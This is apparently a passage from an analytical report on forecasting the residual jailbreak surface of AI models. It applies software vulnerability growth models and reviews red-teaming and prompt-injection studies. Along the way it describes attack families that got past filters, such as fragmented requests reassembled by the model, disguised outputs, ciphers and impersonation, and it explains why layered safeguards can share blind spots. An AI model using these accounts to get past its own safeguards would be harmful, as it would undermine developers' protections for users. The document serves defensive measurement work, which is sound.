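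A more basic objection is that one discovery often leads to another. In *Software Security Growth Modeling*, Ozment (2006) applied seven models to two versions of 54 months of OpenBSD vulnerability data. The models passed their tests only on the version that left out dependent reports, such as several related vulnerabilities found together. Of the three models accurate enough to use, Musa's logarithmic model again predicted the next report best.

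Removing related reports makes the data fit the models' assumptions, but it also changes what the models forecast. Suppose a researcher discovers a new kind of mistake and reports six examples of it in a week. Counting them as one find gives a smoother curve, but that curve forecasts bursts of discovery, even though attackers could exploit each of the six flaws separately. Ozment and Schechter merged closely related reports that arrived within a few days of each other. They also had to count some patches that fixed several secret flaws as a single vulnerability, and warned that this could make the supply of vulnerabilities appear to run out faster than it did.

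Ozment later broadened this criticism, arguing in *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models* that most vulnerability discovery models are theoretically unsound, particularly because they assume that people discover vulnerabilities independently. Ozment's *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security* adds that many of the terms lack accepted definitions, so researchers do not always apply the models as their designers intended.

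New ideas can also reverse a decline in the discovery rate. Rescorla imagines a type of error called a "Foo Overflow". Once researchers learn that such errors exist, they find many in one product, and then the easy ones run out. The discovery rate rises and falls without the change in the software's original supply of holes that the model assumes. An analyst who fitted a geometric curve to the end of this burst would forecast a long quiet period, but the rate would rise again once someone thought of another kind of error.

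In the Boeing experiments, the computer drew every input from the same mixture and did not adjust to earlier failures, so each fault had a fixed chance of appearing. That is why the lines were so clean. A red-teamer, by contrast, may abandon an approach after an hour or spend a week on a promising weakness. Some jailbreak classes are probably still thousands of times easier to trigger than others, as the faults were, and early fixes probably still tend to help more than later ones. It is much less certain that the decay factor will be constant, because it depends on the search as well as the system.

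A developer could repeat the Boeing design on an AI model's filters. An automated attacker would draw its attempts from a fixed mixture, and the developer would patch each new class as it was found. The developer would then restore the original filters and repeat the process 50 times to measure how quickly the discovery rate falls for that attacker and how much the curve varies by chance. Human red-teamers would be much harder to test this way because they would remember what had worked in earlier runs.

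## When rare classes are more common than the model assumes

A geometric forecast can fail even if finding or fixing one jailbreak class never affects another. The model assumes that discovery rates fall steeply from the easiest class to the hardest. With a factor of 0.8, the 50th-easiest class is about 56,000 times harder to find than the easiest. If it were only 2,500 times harder, testers would keep finding new classes for much longer. The examples below exclude dependence between classes by holding each class's rate constant until the developer fixes that class.

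### Power-law tails

In a power law, the a-th easiest class has the rate

pₐ = c / a^s

where c is the rate of the easiest class and s determines how fast the rates fall. At s = 2, the second class has a quarter of the first one's rate, and the tenth has a hundredth. Each class is harder to find than the one before, but by a shrinking margin: the 11th class has 83% of the tenth's rate. In the geometric example, each class has 80% of the previous one's rate, however far down the list it is.

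The exponent s has to be above 1. Otherwise the rates of the infinitely many classes would sum to infinity, and testers would immediately find endless new classes. Miller shows that as s falls towards 1, a suitably scaled model approaches a constant discovery rate, so fixes bring no improvement.

After t hours, testers have probably found most of the classes with rates above 1/t and few of those with rates below it. Under a power law, class number a has rate c/a^s, which stays above 1/t until a reaches about (ct)^(1/s), so the number of classes found grows as t^(1/s). Under the geometric model, it grows only as the logarithm of t.

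Adding up each class's chance of discovery gives a more exact result:

n(t) = Σ [1 − exp(−ct/a^s)] ≈ Γ(1 − 1/s) (ct)^(1/s) − 1/2

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Miller derived the first term for a version of the model in which the rates scatter randomly around the power law. When the rates follow the power law exactly, the expected count is about half a class lower. At s = 2 the gamma term equals √π, so

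n(t) ≈ √(πct) − 1/2

The connection also works in reverse, so a long enough discovery record would reveal the tail. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) surveys the equivalent problem of throwing balls into boxes that differ in how easy they are to hit. For exponents above 1, the number of occupied boxes grows as a power of the number of throws only if the boxes' probabilities follow a power law, apart from factors that change more slowly.

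### The ten-class example with a different tail

Suppose c is 0.1 finds an hour and s is 2. By hour 333 the formula gives 9.7 classes, close to the ten in the geometric example. By hour 1,333 it gives 20.0, so testers would find about 10 more classes in the next 1,000 hours. The table adds two other exponents, with c adjusted so each power law also gives 9.7 classes by hour 333.

| Pattern of class rates | New classes in 1,000 hours | In 10,000 hours | In a million hours |
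|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, factor 0.8 | 6 | 15 | 35 |
| Power law, s = 3 | 6 | 22 | about 140 |
| Power law, s = 2 | 10 | 47 | 550 |
| Power law, s = 1.5 | 16 | 91 | about 2,100 |

The geometric row uses Moranda's formula for the whole system, but giving each class its own geometric rate would change each forecast by less than one class. The large differences come from the tail. At s = 3, the power law matches the geometric forecast for the next 1,000 hours but predicts four times as many finds in a million hours. A forecast may therefore be accurate over the next few months of testing but badly wrong about what a large number of attackers will find after release.

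Ten finds are too few to tell these tails apart. Over the first 333 hours, the expected counts under the geometric model and the power law with s = 2 never differ by more than about two-thirds of a class. Gnedin and colleagues give the variance of the count at time t as the expected count at 2t minus the expected count at t. For the power law at hour 333, the variance is 4.2, so the standard deviation is about two classes.

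At hour 1,333, the power law predicts 20 classes in total and the geometric model predicts 16. The power law's standard deviation is about three, so a total of 16 would be unsurprising under either model. By hour 10,333, the predictions are 56 and 25, far enough apart for the data to clearly favour one model. Reaching that hour would take about 30 times as much testing as the first ten finds did.

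The choice of tail also affects how much testing a developer should plan. Under the power law with s = 2, the discovery rate falls only as the inverse square root of testing time. The mean wait for a new class would reach 1,000 hours only after about 79,000 hours of testing, when testers would have found 157 classes. Under the geometric model, it would reach 1,000 hours after 3,960 hours of testing.

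A floor rate is less useful when the tail is heavy. In the geometric example, the classes beyond the 50th hardly matter, but under the power law they produce a find about every 500 hours. With a floor of one find per 10,000 hours, 31 classes are above the floor, but about 27 of the 47 new finds in the next 10,000 hours would come from classes below it. A developer who reported only those 31 classes would leave out most of the new finds.

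One warning sign is an estimated decay factor that rises slowly towards 1 as the campaign continues. If testers found the power-law classes in order from most to least common, the first fix would remove 61% of the remaining discovery rate, the tenth about 10% and the hundredth about 1%. Satellite program B in the Boeing experiments showed a similar rise, although its five fixes are too few to identify a power law.

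If the target is frozen, testers can find the same class repeatedly, so the number of classes found exactly once provides another sign. Gnedin and colleagues show that under a power law with s = 2, about half of the classes found will have appeared exactly once, even after very long testing. In the geometric example, the expected number found exactly once stays between four and five while the total number of classes found keeps growing. The two models predict almost the same number of these single-appearance classes at hour 333, but at hour 10,333 the power law predicts about 28 and the geometric model about 4.5.

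### Precedents in software

Repeated debugging of small programs suggested geometric failure rates, but according to Miller, R. W. Phillips saw a power law in some IBM software, where the number of design errors at each failure rate was proportional to an inverse power of that rate. Miller suggested that different types of software might have characteristic patterns. A commercial AI model is more like a large deployed product than a small test program, but this is only an analogy.

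Combining components can also break a geometric pattern. Miller pointed out in 1988 that if two modules each have geometric fault rates, the faults of the combined program generally do not. The same could happen in an AI system with several safeguards. Suppose the classes that get past one safeguard have geometric rates with a factor of 0.5, and those that get past another have a factor of 0.95. In the long run, each tenfold increase in effort would add about 3 classes from the first set and 45 from the second. If the first set were easier to find, a forecast based on early finds would miss most of the later ones.

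Rates can also fall more slowly than in a geometric model but faster than under any power law. *Small counts in the infinite occupancy scheme* (2008) gives the example of rates proportional to exp(−a^β), with β between 0 and 1. At β = 1/2, the number of finds grows roughly as the square of the logarithm of effort. An analyst who compares only a geometric model with a power law therefore leaves out these intermediate cases.

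### Does a catalogue of failures grow logarithmically?

For the ordinary mistakes of language models, *The Architecture of Errors* assumes a pattern close to the geometric one. It postulates that within a fixed application, the number of named failure modes seen after T failures is at most

A + σ ln T

until it reaches a ceiling set by the application. A and σ are constants that depend on the application, and the postulate holds only while the tasks, users and standards for judging answers stay the same.

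The paper estimates σ at between 0.87 and 1.85 from three published catalogues of errors in general tasks, coding and mathematics. The highest value comes from a catalogue that sorts roughly 10,000 failures into 17 categories (17/ln(10,000) ≈ 1.85). In a geometric model with a separate rate for each mode, a σ of 1.85 would make each mode about 58% as frequent as the one before. If discovery follows the bound closely, finding five more modes would take about 15 times as many failures.

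*The Architecture of Errors* itself points out that a catalogue dominated by a few modes need not grow logarithmically. Word counts are the standard example. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank, so the number of different words in a text grows as a power of the text's length, typically with an exponent of about 0.5 (Heaps' law). The jailbreak example with s = 2 has the same growth.

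The 17 categories are consistent with either kind of growth. If they are the endpoint of a power law, the exponent is about 0.3, and finding five more modes would take only two to three times as many failures, rather than 15 times as many. The total also depends on the people who drew up the catalogue, and they may have preferred a short, readable list. By contrast, the automatic grouping in *WildTeaming at Scale* produced thousands of clusters.

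The subsampling test that *The Architecture of Errors* describes as missing could distinguish logarithmic from power-law growth by counting the modes in samples of different sizes. Each doubling of the sample adds the same number of modes if growth is logarithmic, but multiplies the number by the same factor if it follows a power law. A version for jailbreaks would need a target that stays fixed, a consistent rule for grouping successful jailbreaks into classes, and far more than ten classes.

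### Evidence from repeated attempts

More data exist on what happens when an attacker keeps trying. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested three automated attacks on two models, using 159 harmful requests. Their method, SABER, gives each request its own probability of success per attempt and assumes that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that survive N attempts is then approximately

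C N^(−α)

where C and α depend on the attack, the model and the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful. If α were 0.4, for example, ten times as many attempts would leave about 40% as many requests unbroken. The decline slows because the easily broken requests drop out first, leaving those that resist most attempts.

SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the percentage of requests that would be broken within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method took each request's observed success rate as its true rate, so it counted any request that survived all 100 attempts as unbreakable. Its average error was 12.04 points. In one test, the attack eventually broke 75% of requests, while SABER predicted 74% and the simpler method 63%. A count of jailbreak classes would have the same kind of error if it treated unseen classes as impossible.

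Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that when a strong attack targets a weaker model, the probability that every attempt fails can shrink exponentially with the number of attempts instead of following a power law. This happens when even the best-protected requests have some minimum chance of success on each attempt.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that a single response to each prompt would show the unwanted behaviour. They then used extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations, to extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to the highest probabilities expected in a much larger set of prompts.

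The method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest success probability by the same factor, moving it closer to zero. For example, suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 1,000. The base-10 logarithm goes from −4 to −3, a factor of 3/4. Multiplying by 3/4 again gives −2.25, so the best of 10,000 prompts should work about once in 180 tries.

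In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. They also fitted a log-normal curve to all the prompts, including the many with very low probabilities. That curve underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the top ten prompts. When they forecast how often a prompt's probability would exceed a fixed threshold, the log-normal curve was wrong by three to four orders of magnitude on average, while the other method was wrong by less than one. A curve that fits typical prompts well can therefore give poor forecasts for the rare prompts that matter most.

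The better method forecasts from only ten probabilities, so chance can noticeably affect the result. The tests extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude. They also relied on later prompts coming from the same distribution as earlier ones, so they don't cover attackers who adapt.

Both methods measure success per query, not the number of jailbreak classes. One attack that Feng and colleagues tested makes random changes to the text of a request. A filter that reversed those changes might stop all 1,000 attempts, and they would then all belong to one class. A power law in the number of attempts can therefore arise within a single class. These experiments show that vulnerability varies greatly between requests or prompts, which makes it less plausible that all classes are equally easy to find. They do not show whether the rates of different classes follow a geometric pattern, a power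 law or something in between.

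## When attack classes are related

Heavy tails can make a geometric forecast inaccurate even when jailbreak classes are unrelated. In practice, many classes are related. Testers who find one class look for others like it, one weakness in a model can underlie several classes, and a fix can close several classes or only the reported variant. All of these violate the independence assumption, but they bias the estimate of how many classes remain in different directions.

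| Relationship | Assumption it breaks | Likely error in the residual count |
|---|---|---|
| One find points testers to related classes | Separate discovery | Too high during a burst of finds, too low after it |
| One weakness underlies several classes | Separate discovery and clean repair | Too high as a count of weaknesses, with too narrow a range around it |
| One fix closes several classes | Clean repair | Too high, because the count includes classes that no longer exist |
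| One fix closes only the reported variant | Clean repair | Too low, because the rest of the class is still open |

The errors from repairs apply only to the version of the geometric model that gives each class its own rate, because Moranda's formula forecasts future finds, not the number of classes.

### A forecast from one family

Suppose a tester gets a new idea to work after one hour. The developer blocks that version, and the tester finds four more variants of the same idea after further waits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. Each variant needs its own patch, so the log lists five classes after 31 hours.

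Each wait is twice as long as the one before, so the geometric model fits this log perfectly, with a starting rate of one find an hour and k = 0.5. After five fixes the rate is 0.5⁵, or one find per 32 hours. The forecast for the next 300 hours is

ln(1 + 300/32) / ln(2) ≈ 3.4

or about three more finds.

Suppose the system also has five families that testers have not yet found, with five variants each. Testers discover each family at a rate of 0.01 an hour, and once they have one variant they quickly find the other four. The chance of discovering a given family within 300 hours is 1 − exp(−3), or 95%, so the expected number of new variants is 5 × 5 × 0.95, or about 24, which is seven times the geometric forecast. Even if testers spent 30 hours on each family they discovered and didn't look for new families during that time, they would still find roughly 20 variants.

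The log does not show these families. The waits grew because the variants of one idea were running out, but the model is fitted as if they were evidence about the whole system. An analyst who fits the model during a burst of finds can make the opposite mistake. If the five variants had been found an hour apart, the estimate of k would be 1 and the forecast would be 300 finds.

Families also make a period without new discoveries weaker evidence that few variants remain. In the next 20 hours, testers would find about 4.5 new variants on average, but the chance of finding none is 37%. If the same 25 variants were unrelated, each with a discovery rate of 0.01 an hour, the average would be the same but the chance of finding none would be less than 1%.

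Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case in which one jailbreak led to another. Government testers built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic had also given the testers documentation of known vulnerabilities, so even their first finds may have depended on other people's earlier discoveries.

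Software engineers have tried to model this kind of dependence. According to *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009), Ohba argued that faults depend on one another through a program's logic, and proposed an S-shaped discovery curve:

m(t) = n[1 − (1 + φt) exp(−φt)]

Here m(t) is the expected number of faults found by time t, n is the total and φ sets the speed of discovery. The discovery rate starts at zero, peaks at t = 1/φ and then falls. At the peak, testers have found 26% of the faults, whatever the values of n and φ. Fitting the geometric model to data from before the peak would probably give a k above 1. However, the S-shape usually appears in data that use calendar time, so some of the early acceleration may come from more people joining the search.

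### Counting families instead of variants

Counting the five variants as one find removes the false decline, and families are more plausibly independent of each other than variants are. But this leaves only one find in the log, which isn't enough to estimate k.

The discovery rate is also very uncertain. Assuming a constant rate, finding one family in 31 hours gives a 95% confidence interval from one per 1,200 hours to one per 6 hours. The expected number of new families in the next 300 hours could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to 54. This range includes the true figure in the example, 4.75, but it is so wide that it also includes almost any other number a developer might have guessed.

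The rate of finding families also depends on which hours are counted. The tester spent one hour looking for a new idea and 30 hours developing it, so the rate could be one family per 31 hours of testing or one per hour of searching. To forecast families, an analyst would need a log that separates these activities.

Finding more families would improve the estimate of k, but slowly. With six families and a best estimate of k = 0.8, the approximate 95% interval for k would run from 0.5 to 1.3. An analyst who counted all 30 variants would get a standard error less than a tenth as large, but only by treating waits within a family as independent. A count of families also leaves out how many variants each one contains. If the untouched families had 50 variants each, the expected number of families would stay the same, but they would contain about 240 variants, which matters if each variant needs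 its own patch.

Grouping related flaws changed the apparent trend in Ozment's OpenBSD data. Ozment counted 79 individual flaws, or 68 finds after merging those that people had discovered or patched together. The yearly counts from 1998 to 2001 were 24, 18, 22 and 13 for individual flaws, and 19, 17, 17 and 13 for merged finds. The decline became less steep because all the merging fell in the first three years. A trend test on the merged data could not rule out a constant discovery rate, although the geometric model had passed its tests on the same data.

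Grouping can also introduce errors, as with the patches that fixed several secret flaws at once. Counting those flaws separately doesn't fix this, because each flaw then gets the date of the patch instead of its earlier discovery date, which makes the supply of flaws appear to last longer. Ozment also considered any filtering of data suspect, even with a good theoretical reason for it.

Researchers have no single agreed definition of a jailbreak family. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) divides attacks into four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms. Red-teamers who found one attack of every mechanism could therefore report four, eight or 17 classes, depending on the level they count. The scheme assigns each attack only to its dominant mechanism, which prevents double counting but hides the other mechanisms in an attack that combines several. It covers only single-message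 attacks.

Testers also spend far more effort on some families than on others. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a red-teaming challenge in which 696 dialogues, or 51%, used impersonation or fictional scenarios, one of the paper's seven attack families. A different family had the highest success rate, at 17.2%. If testers stopped finding new attacks in the most used family, the other six might still be largely unexplored.

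*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks from bug bounties, government testers and academic papers, and 19 of them involved ciphers. The researchers chose the jailbreaks to study model capabilities, so this share doesn't measure how common ciphers are among jailbreaks generally. But it shows that a varied collection of 28 jailbreaks can contain far fewer than 28 unrelated ideas.

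### Few skills, many combinations

Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new jailbreaks are mostly new combinations of "adversarial skills" from earlier attacks. These skills are the building blocks of an attack, such as presenting a request as academic work.

To test this, they used an automated pipeline to extract 16,901 skills from 32 attack papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. Many were near-duplicates, and the pipeline compressed the full set into a dictionary of about 397 basic skills. They built the dictionary from attacks dating from before 15 August 2024 and tested whether it could explain the skills in later attacks.

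*Adversarial Déjà Vu* reports that five to seven dictionary entries were enough, on average, to reconstruct each unseen skill. As the dictionary drew on more attacks, a score for how well it explained new attacks rose and then levelled off. Dabas and colleagues interpret this plateau as a sign that new attacks are becoming less novel.

This is good evidence that published attacks share ingredients, so testers probably don't discover them independently. It is weaker evidence that few ingredients remain to be found, because a mixture of several broad skills can approximate many different ideas. Researchers also read one another's papers, so the published literature may be more repetitive than bounty hunters' private work.

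Even a complete list of skills would leave room for many jailbreak classes. With 400 skills, the number of possible pairs is

400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800

and the number of possible groups of three is about 10.6 million. Most combinations probably achieve nothing, but if only one pair in 1,000 worked, there would still be about 80 working pairs. Larger combinations are also realistic. The prompts in the WildTeaming collection used about six tactics each, on average.

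A catalogue of skills can therefore look complete long before testers have tried most combinations. Trying 1,000 random pairs would use about 397 of the 400 skills but only about 1% of the possible pairs. An analyst who saw the list of skills levelling off might wrongly conclude that the list of jailbreak classes was too.

The effect of a fix depends on whether it blocks a skill or a combination. Completely blocking 40 of the 400 skills would remove 19% of the pairs, while 40 patches that each blocked one reported pair would remove 0.05%. Dabas and colleagues tried to get the broader benefit by training models to resist many different combinations of skills. The training made two small open-weight models more resistant to unseen attacks, and the results suggested that covering more skills mattered more than adding training examples.

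Combinations of jailbreaks affect harm as well as the count. Anthropic's draft severity scale lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's rating if combining it with other open findings creates a materially worse risk.

### One weakness behind several classes

Jailbreaks that look quite different can also have related effects inside the model. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) measured the "refusal feature" in three open-weight models. This is the average difference in a model's internal activity between harmful and harmless requests. Four attack methods, including handwritten templates and automated searches for odd strings of text, all shifted the model's activity in the direction associated with harmless requests. When the researchers restored the refusal feature to its usual value for harmful requests, the success rates of all four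 methods fell sharply.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested a wider range of jailbreaks. For each type, they measured how the jailbreak changed a model's internal activity on 282 harmful requests and averaged the changes. The result was a "jailbreak vector", a list of numbers that they could subtract from the model's activity while it wrote its answer. If subtracting one type's vector also stopped other types, the types would probably have something in common.

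The main tests used attacks that had already succeeded against four open-weight models. Subtracting a jailbreak vector left an average of 0.1% to 4.5% of the attacks working, depending on the model, compared with 57% to 71% for a random vector of the same size. The averages include some tests of a vector against its own attack type, but most were against other types.

Jailbreaks that the same vector stops do not necessarily share a cause, because a vector that simply made the model more likely to refuse would also stop jailbreaks that worked in different ways. Ball and colleagues examined one possible cause by removing the part of each vector that corresponds to how harmful a request appears to the model. With the altered vectors, 30% to 48% of attacks still worked on three of the models, which suggests that these jailbreaks succeed largely by making requests seem less harmful to the model.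 The change made little difference on the fourth model. Ball and colleagues concluded that this mechanism was central for most of the models but was not the only one.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025). They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and recorded which ones succeeded against five open-weight models. They then trained probes to predict success from a model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before it responded. If all jailbreaks depended on the same feature, a probe trained on some methods should also work on others.

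The probes were at least 70% accurate for attack methods they had seen in training, and more than 80% accurate on three of the five models. The researchers then left one successful method at a time out of training and tested the probes on it. On four of the models, average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64%, where chance is 50%. On the fifth, which had no explicit safety training, average accuracy was 74% to 79%. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different methods exploit different features, although they acknowledge that a universal feature might exist that their probes could not detect.

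Low accuracy could also result from a difference in success rates. The probes were trained on data in which half the attempts succeeded, so a probe that had identified the right feature could still make many mistakes on a new method that succeeded much more or less often.

The two sets of results are compatible. Many attacks could end up suppressing refusal, which would explain why one vector can stop them all, while the features that determine whether a particular attempt succeeds in suppressing it could still differ between methods. Ball and colleagues' own data fit this explanation, since the jailbreaks that most reduced a request's apparent harmfulness were not always the most successful.

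The number of classes that remain depends on where the developer makes the repair. Training that strengthened refusal itself might close many classes at once, including undiscovered ones. Filters aimed at individual routes would leave the other routes open. All three studies used relatively small open-weight models without separate filters, so commercial systems may have other shared weaknesses, including in the filters themselves.

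### Fixes that are broader or narrower than one class

Anthropic's redesign of its filters shows how one repair can affect several classes. Two attack families had got past the older system. In one, attackers scattered a harmful request through a longer text and had the model reassemble it. In the other, they had the model disguise its answer. Both worked because each of the system's two filters checked only part of the exchange.

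Anthropic's exchange classifier, which does see it, targeted both families at once, however many classes each contained. Testers still found two high-risk vulnerabilities, and the classifier increased the cost of running the filters by about 50%. In an account of its work with government testers, Anthropic says that after they reported one sophisticated universal jailbreak, it also restructured its safeguards to address "the underlying vulnerability class" instead of patching that jailbreak alone.

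Such repairs can make a residual count far too high. In the earlier example with ten finds, 14 unfound classes were above the floor rate. If each of the ten fixes had also closed one of those classes, only four would remain. The log would look the same at the time of the forecast, and the error would show only when the expected later finds did not occur.

Other repairs are too narrow. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how well a fix based on a single example carries over to related attacks. They took one successful example of each of six attack strategies, had a language model write up to 1,000 similar attacks per strategy, and trained an input filter on the results. The filter cut the success rate of the original strategies by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of unseen variants, such as the same strategy with a different encoding, by a factor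 of just over 15.

The type of fix made a large difference. Filters that searched the text for patterns also worked well against the original strategies after one example, but lost much more of their effectiveness against the variants. Two developers responding to the same report could therefore close different numbers of classes.

Suppose a fix reduces the success rate of a related class 15-fold, and the discovery rate falls in proportion. If the class had a discovery rate of 0.02 an hour, the mean wait to find it rises from 50 hours to 750. This is a real improvement, but the class still counts as remaining because its discovery rate is well above a floor of one find per 10,000 hours. A fix could therefore remove 93% of the discovery rate of every related class without reducing the residual count.

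Partial fixes also change the shape of the discovery curve by turning easy classes into hard ones, which adds to the tail that a geometric forecast tends to underestimate. A developer could measure this by retesting known variants after each patch and recording how much harder each one has become, instead of marking the whole class as closed.

### Separate programs, shared mistakes

Because any one fix has limits, developers often add another layer of safeguards. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. Software engineers once hoped for a similar benefit from N-version programming, in which several people separately write versions of the same program and the computer accepts the answer most versions give. Interest in the idea has returned now that AI can write programs cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability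 via N-version programming?* (2026).

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar reflections justify launching an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification but were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on another million random tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

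The individual programs were reliable: six never failed, and the rest were correct on more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, too large to be chance. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. In four versions, for example, the programmer had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer because of rounding. Students at both universities made the same kinds of mistakes, so a shared teacher or classroom can't fully explain them.

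Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people get them wrong in the same way. Ordinary testing may also catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If red-teaming does the same, the classes that remain after a long campaign may be the most likely to get past several safeguards at once.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one application, and that multiple versions might still improve reliability, though by less than if the versions failed independently. If the same tenfold excess applied to the two filters, one attack in 1,000 would get past both instead of one in 10,000, which would still be much better than a single filter.

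Defense layers that work in different ways may share fewer mistakes. On Anthropic's recorded jailbreak attempts, a probe's scores were less correlated with a separate filter model's scores than two filter models' scores were with each other, even though the detectors had learned from similar training data. This helps explain why combining a probe with a filter worked better than combining two filters.

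Two red teams that never communicate may still miss the same jailbreak classes because those classes are hard for anyone to think of. This is a problem for estimates based on the overlap between teams' findings.

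## When attackers adapt, hold back or improve

The geometric model assumes that testers look for jailbreaks in the same way throughout a campaign. People and AI models rarely do, because they choose each attack based on what has already failed, what the developer has patched and what they stand to gain.

### Effort, skill and what is left

The number of new jailbreak classes that testers find in a month is roughly a product of three things:

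finds per month = hours worked × skill × openness

Openness is the total rate at which a tester of standard skill would find the classes still open. Skill is how fast the actual testers work relative to that standard. A geometric model attributes any decline in the number of new classes found to openness, but a fall in hours or skill lowers that number just as much.

Suppose a system has so many jailbreak classes that fixing a few dozen doesn't noticeably slow the discovery of others, and testers find new ones at a rate of 0.1 an hour. They work 160 hours in the first month, then lose interest, and their hours fall by 20% a month. They find 16 classes that month, about 13 in the second, 10 in the third and only one or two in the twelfth. Moranda's version for periodic counts fits this decline perfectly with k = 0.8 and predicts a total of 16/(1 − 0.8), or 80. The testers have found about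 75 by the end of the year, so an analyst would report that five or six remain. But a fresh team working 160 hours a month would find 16 more in its first month.

The expected total after t months is 80 × (1 − 0.8^t). Jelinski and Moranda's model gives the same curve for a system with 80 equally easy classes and testers who never slow down, so we can't tell from monthly counts whether the team is tired or the system is nearly clean. We could tell here from a log of hours, but if the testers kept working 160 hours a month while running out of ideas, their discoveries per hour would fall too, and the log would look the same as one from an improving system.

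Adaptation can also hide a real decline in the number of classes left. For example, a system might have only 20 classes, and its testers might know which ideas the developer has already blocked and always move on to one that is still open. If each new class takes them about 10 hours to develop, however many are left, they find classes at a steady 0.1 an hour until they run out at about hour 200. At hour 150, with 15 classes found, the best estimate of k would be about 1, and the model would forecast 100 more finds in the next 1,000 hours, although only five classes remain. If the testers had searched at random from the same starting rate, their finds would have slowed down, and they would have found the last class after about 720 hours on average.

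Suppose each fix multiplies openness by k and each find multiplies the testers' skill by g. We can estimate only the product, kg, from a log of hours and finds. If kg is 0.8 and skill is constant, k is 0.8 and 11% of the original openness remains after ten fixes. If testers work 25% faster after each find, k is 0.64 and about 1% remains. If they work 20% slower after each find, k is 1 and the fixes have not reduced openness.

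### Learning from failed attempts

In the exponential model, a hundred attempts by one attacker are equivalent to single attempts by a hundred attackers who never communicate. At OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GPT-Red* with attacks that try to make a model violate higher-priority instructions, such as never revealing a PIN. The attacker was an AI model that was not trained during the test. In one condition, it made independent attempts. In the other, it made attempts in sequence and could see how the target had responded to earlier ones.

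More attempts helped in both conditions, but the sequential attacker succeeded on more tasks with the same number of queries, and its advantage was largest when it had many queries. An attacker's failures can therefore make its next attempt more likely to succeed, so a long unsuccessful search is weaker evidence that a system is secure than the exponential model implies.

Refining an attack may still bring diminishing returns. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used an automated attacker that could revise its prompts over three steps. About half of its successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step, and few came at the third. This result is compatible with OpenAI's, because the requests that failed at the first step were probably harder and three steps give the attacker little chance to learn.

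Training changes an attacker much more than a few revisions can. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red mainly to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material such as a web page or email to hijack an AI agent that reads it. During training, GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, while a group of defender models earned rewards for resisting them and completing their original tasks. Both sides improved together. The run used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the same stage of training its recent commercial models.

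In a smaller experiment with the same method, Wallace and colleagues plotted the attacker's success rate during training. The rate fell when the defender learned to resist an approach and rose again when the attacker found a new one. Some of the more complex kinds of attack emerged only late in training. An analyst who fitted a geometric curve to one of the declines would have forecast few successful attacks just before the success rate rose again.

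Limited training can also narrow an attacker's search. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a small set of strategies. Training against many defenders made it look for each one's particular weaknesses, and the resulting attacks did not always work on the others. A red team that has spent months on one system may similarly have become very good at a few kinds of attack. If so, its failure to find new jailbreaks is weak evidence about other kinds.

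Wallace and colleagues warn that models trained on limited sets of attacks can remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. They cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), a study of stronger adaptive attacks that bypass defences.

### The same system with different searchers

How quickly a discovery curve flattens depends on who is searching. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, the model it was built from, the same ten tasks, which involved making a coding agent leak data. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. If only GPT-5.5 had been tested, its plateau would have looked like the limit of what an attacker could do.

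Human testers also left much undiscovered. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a shorter account of the same project, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios from a prompt-injection competition and human red-teamers in 13%, both against GPT-5.1. Access to the target explains part of the gap. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and did much better when it could query the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may still think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. The percentages also count scenarios rather than classes of attack, and one class may work in many scenarios.

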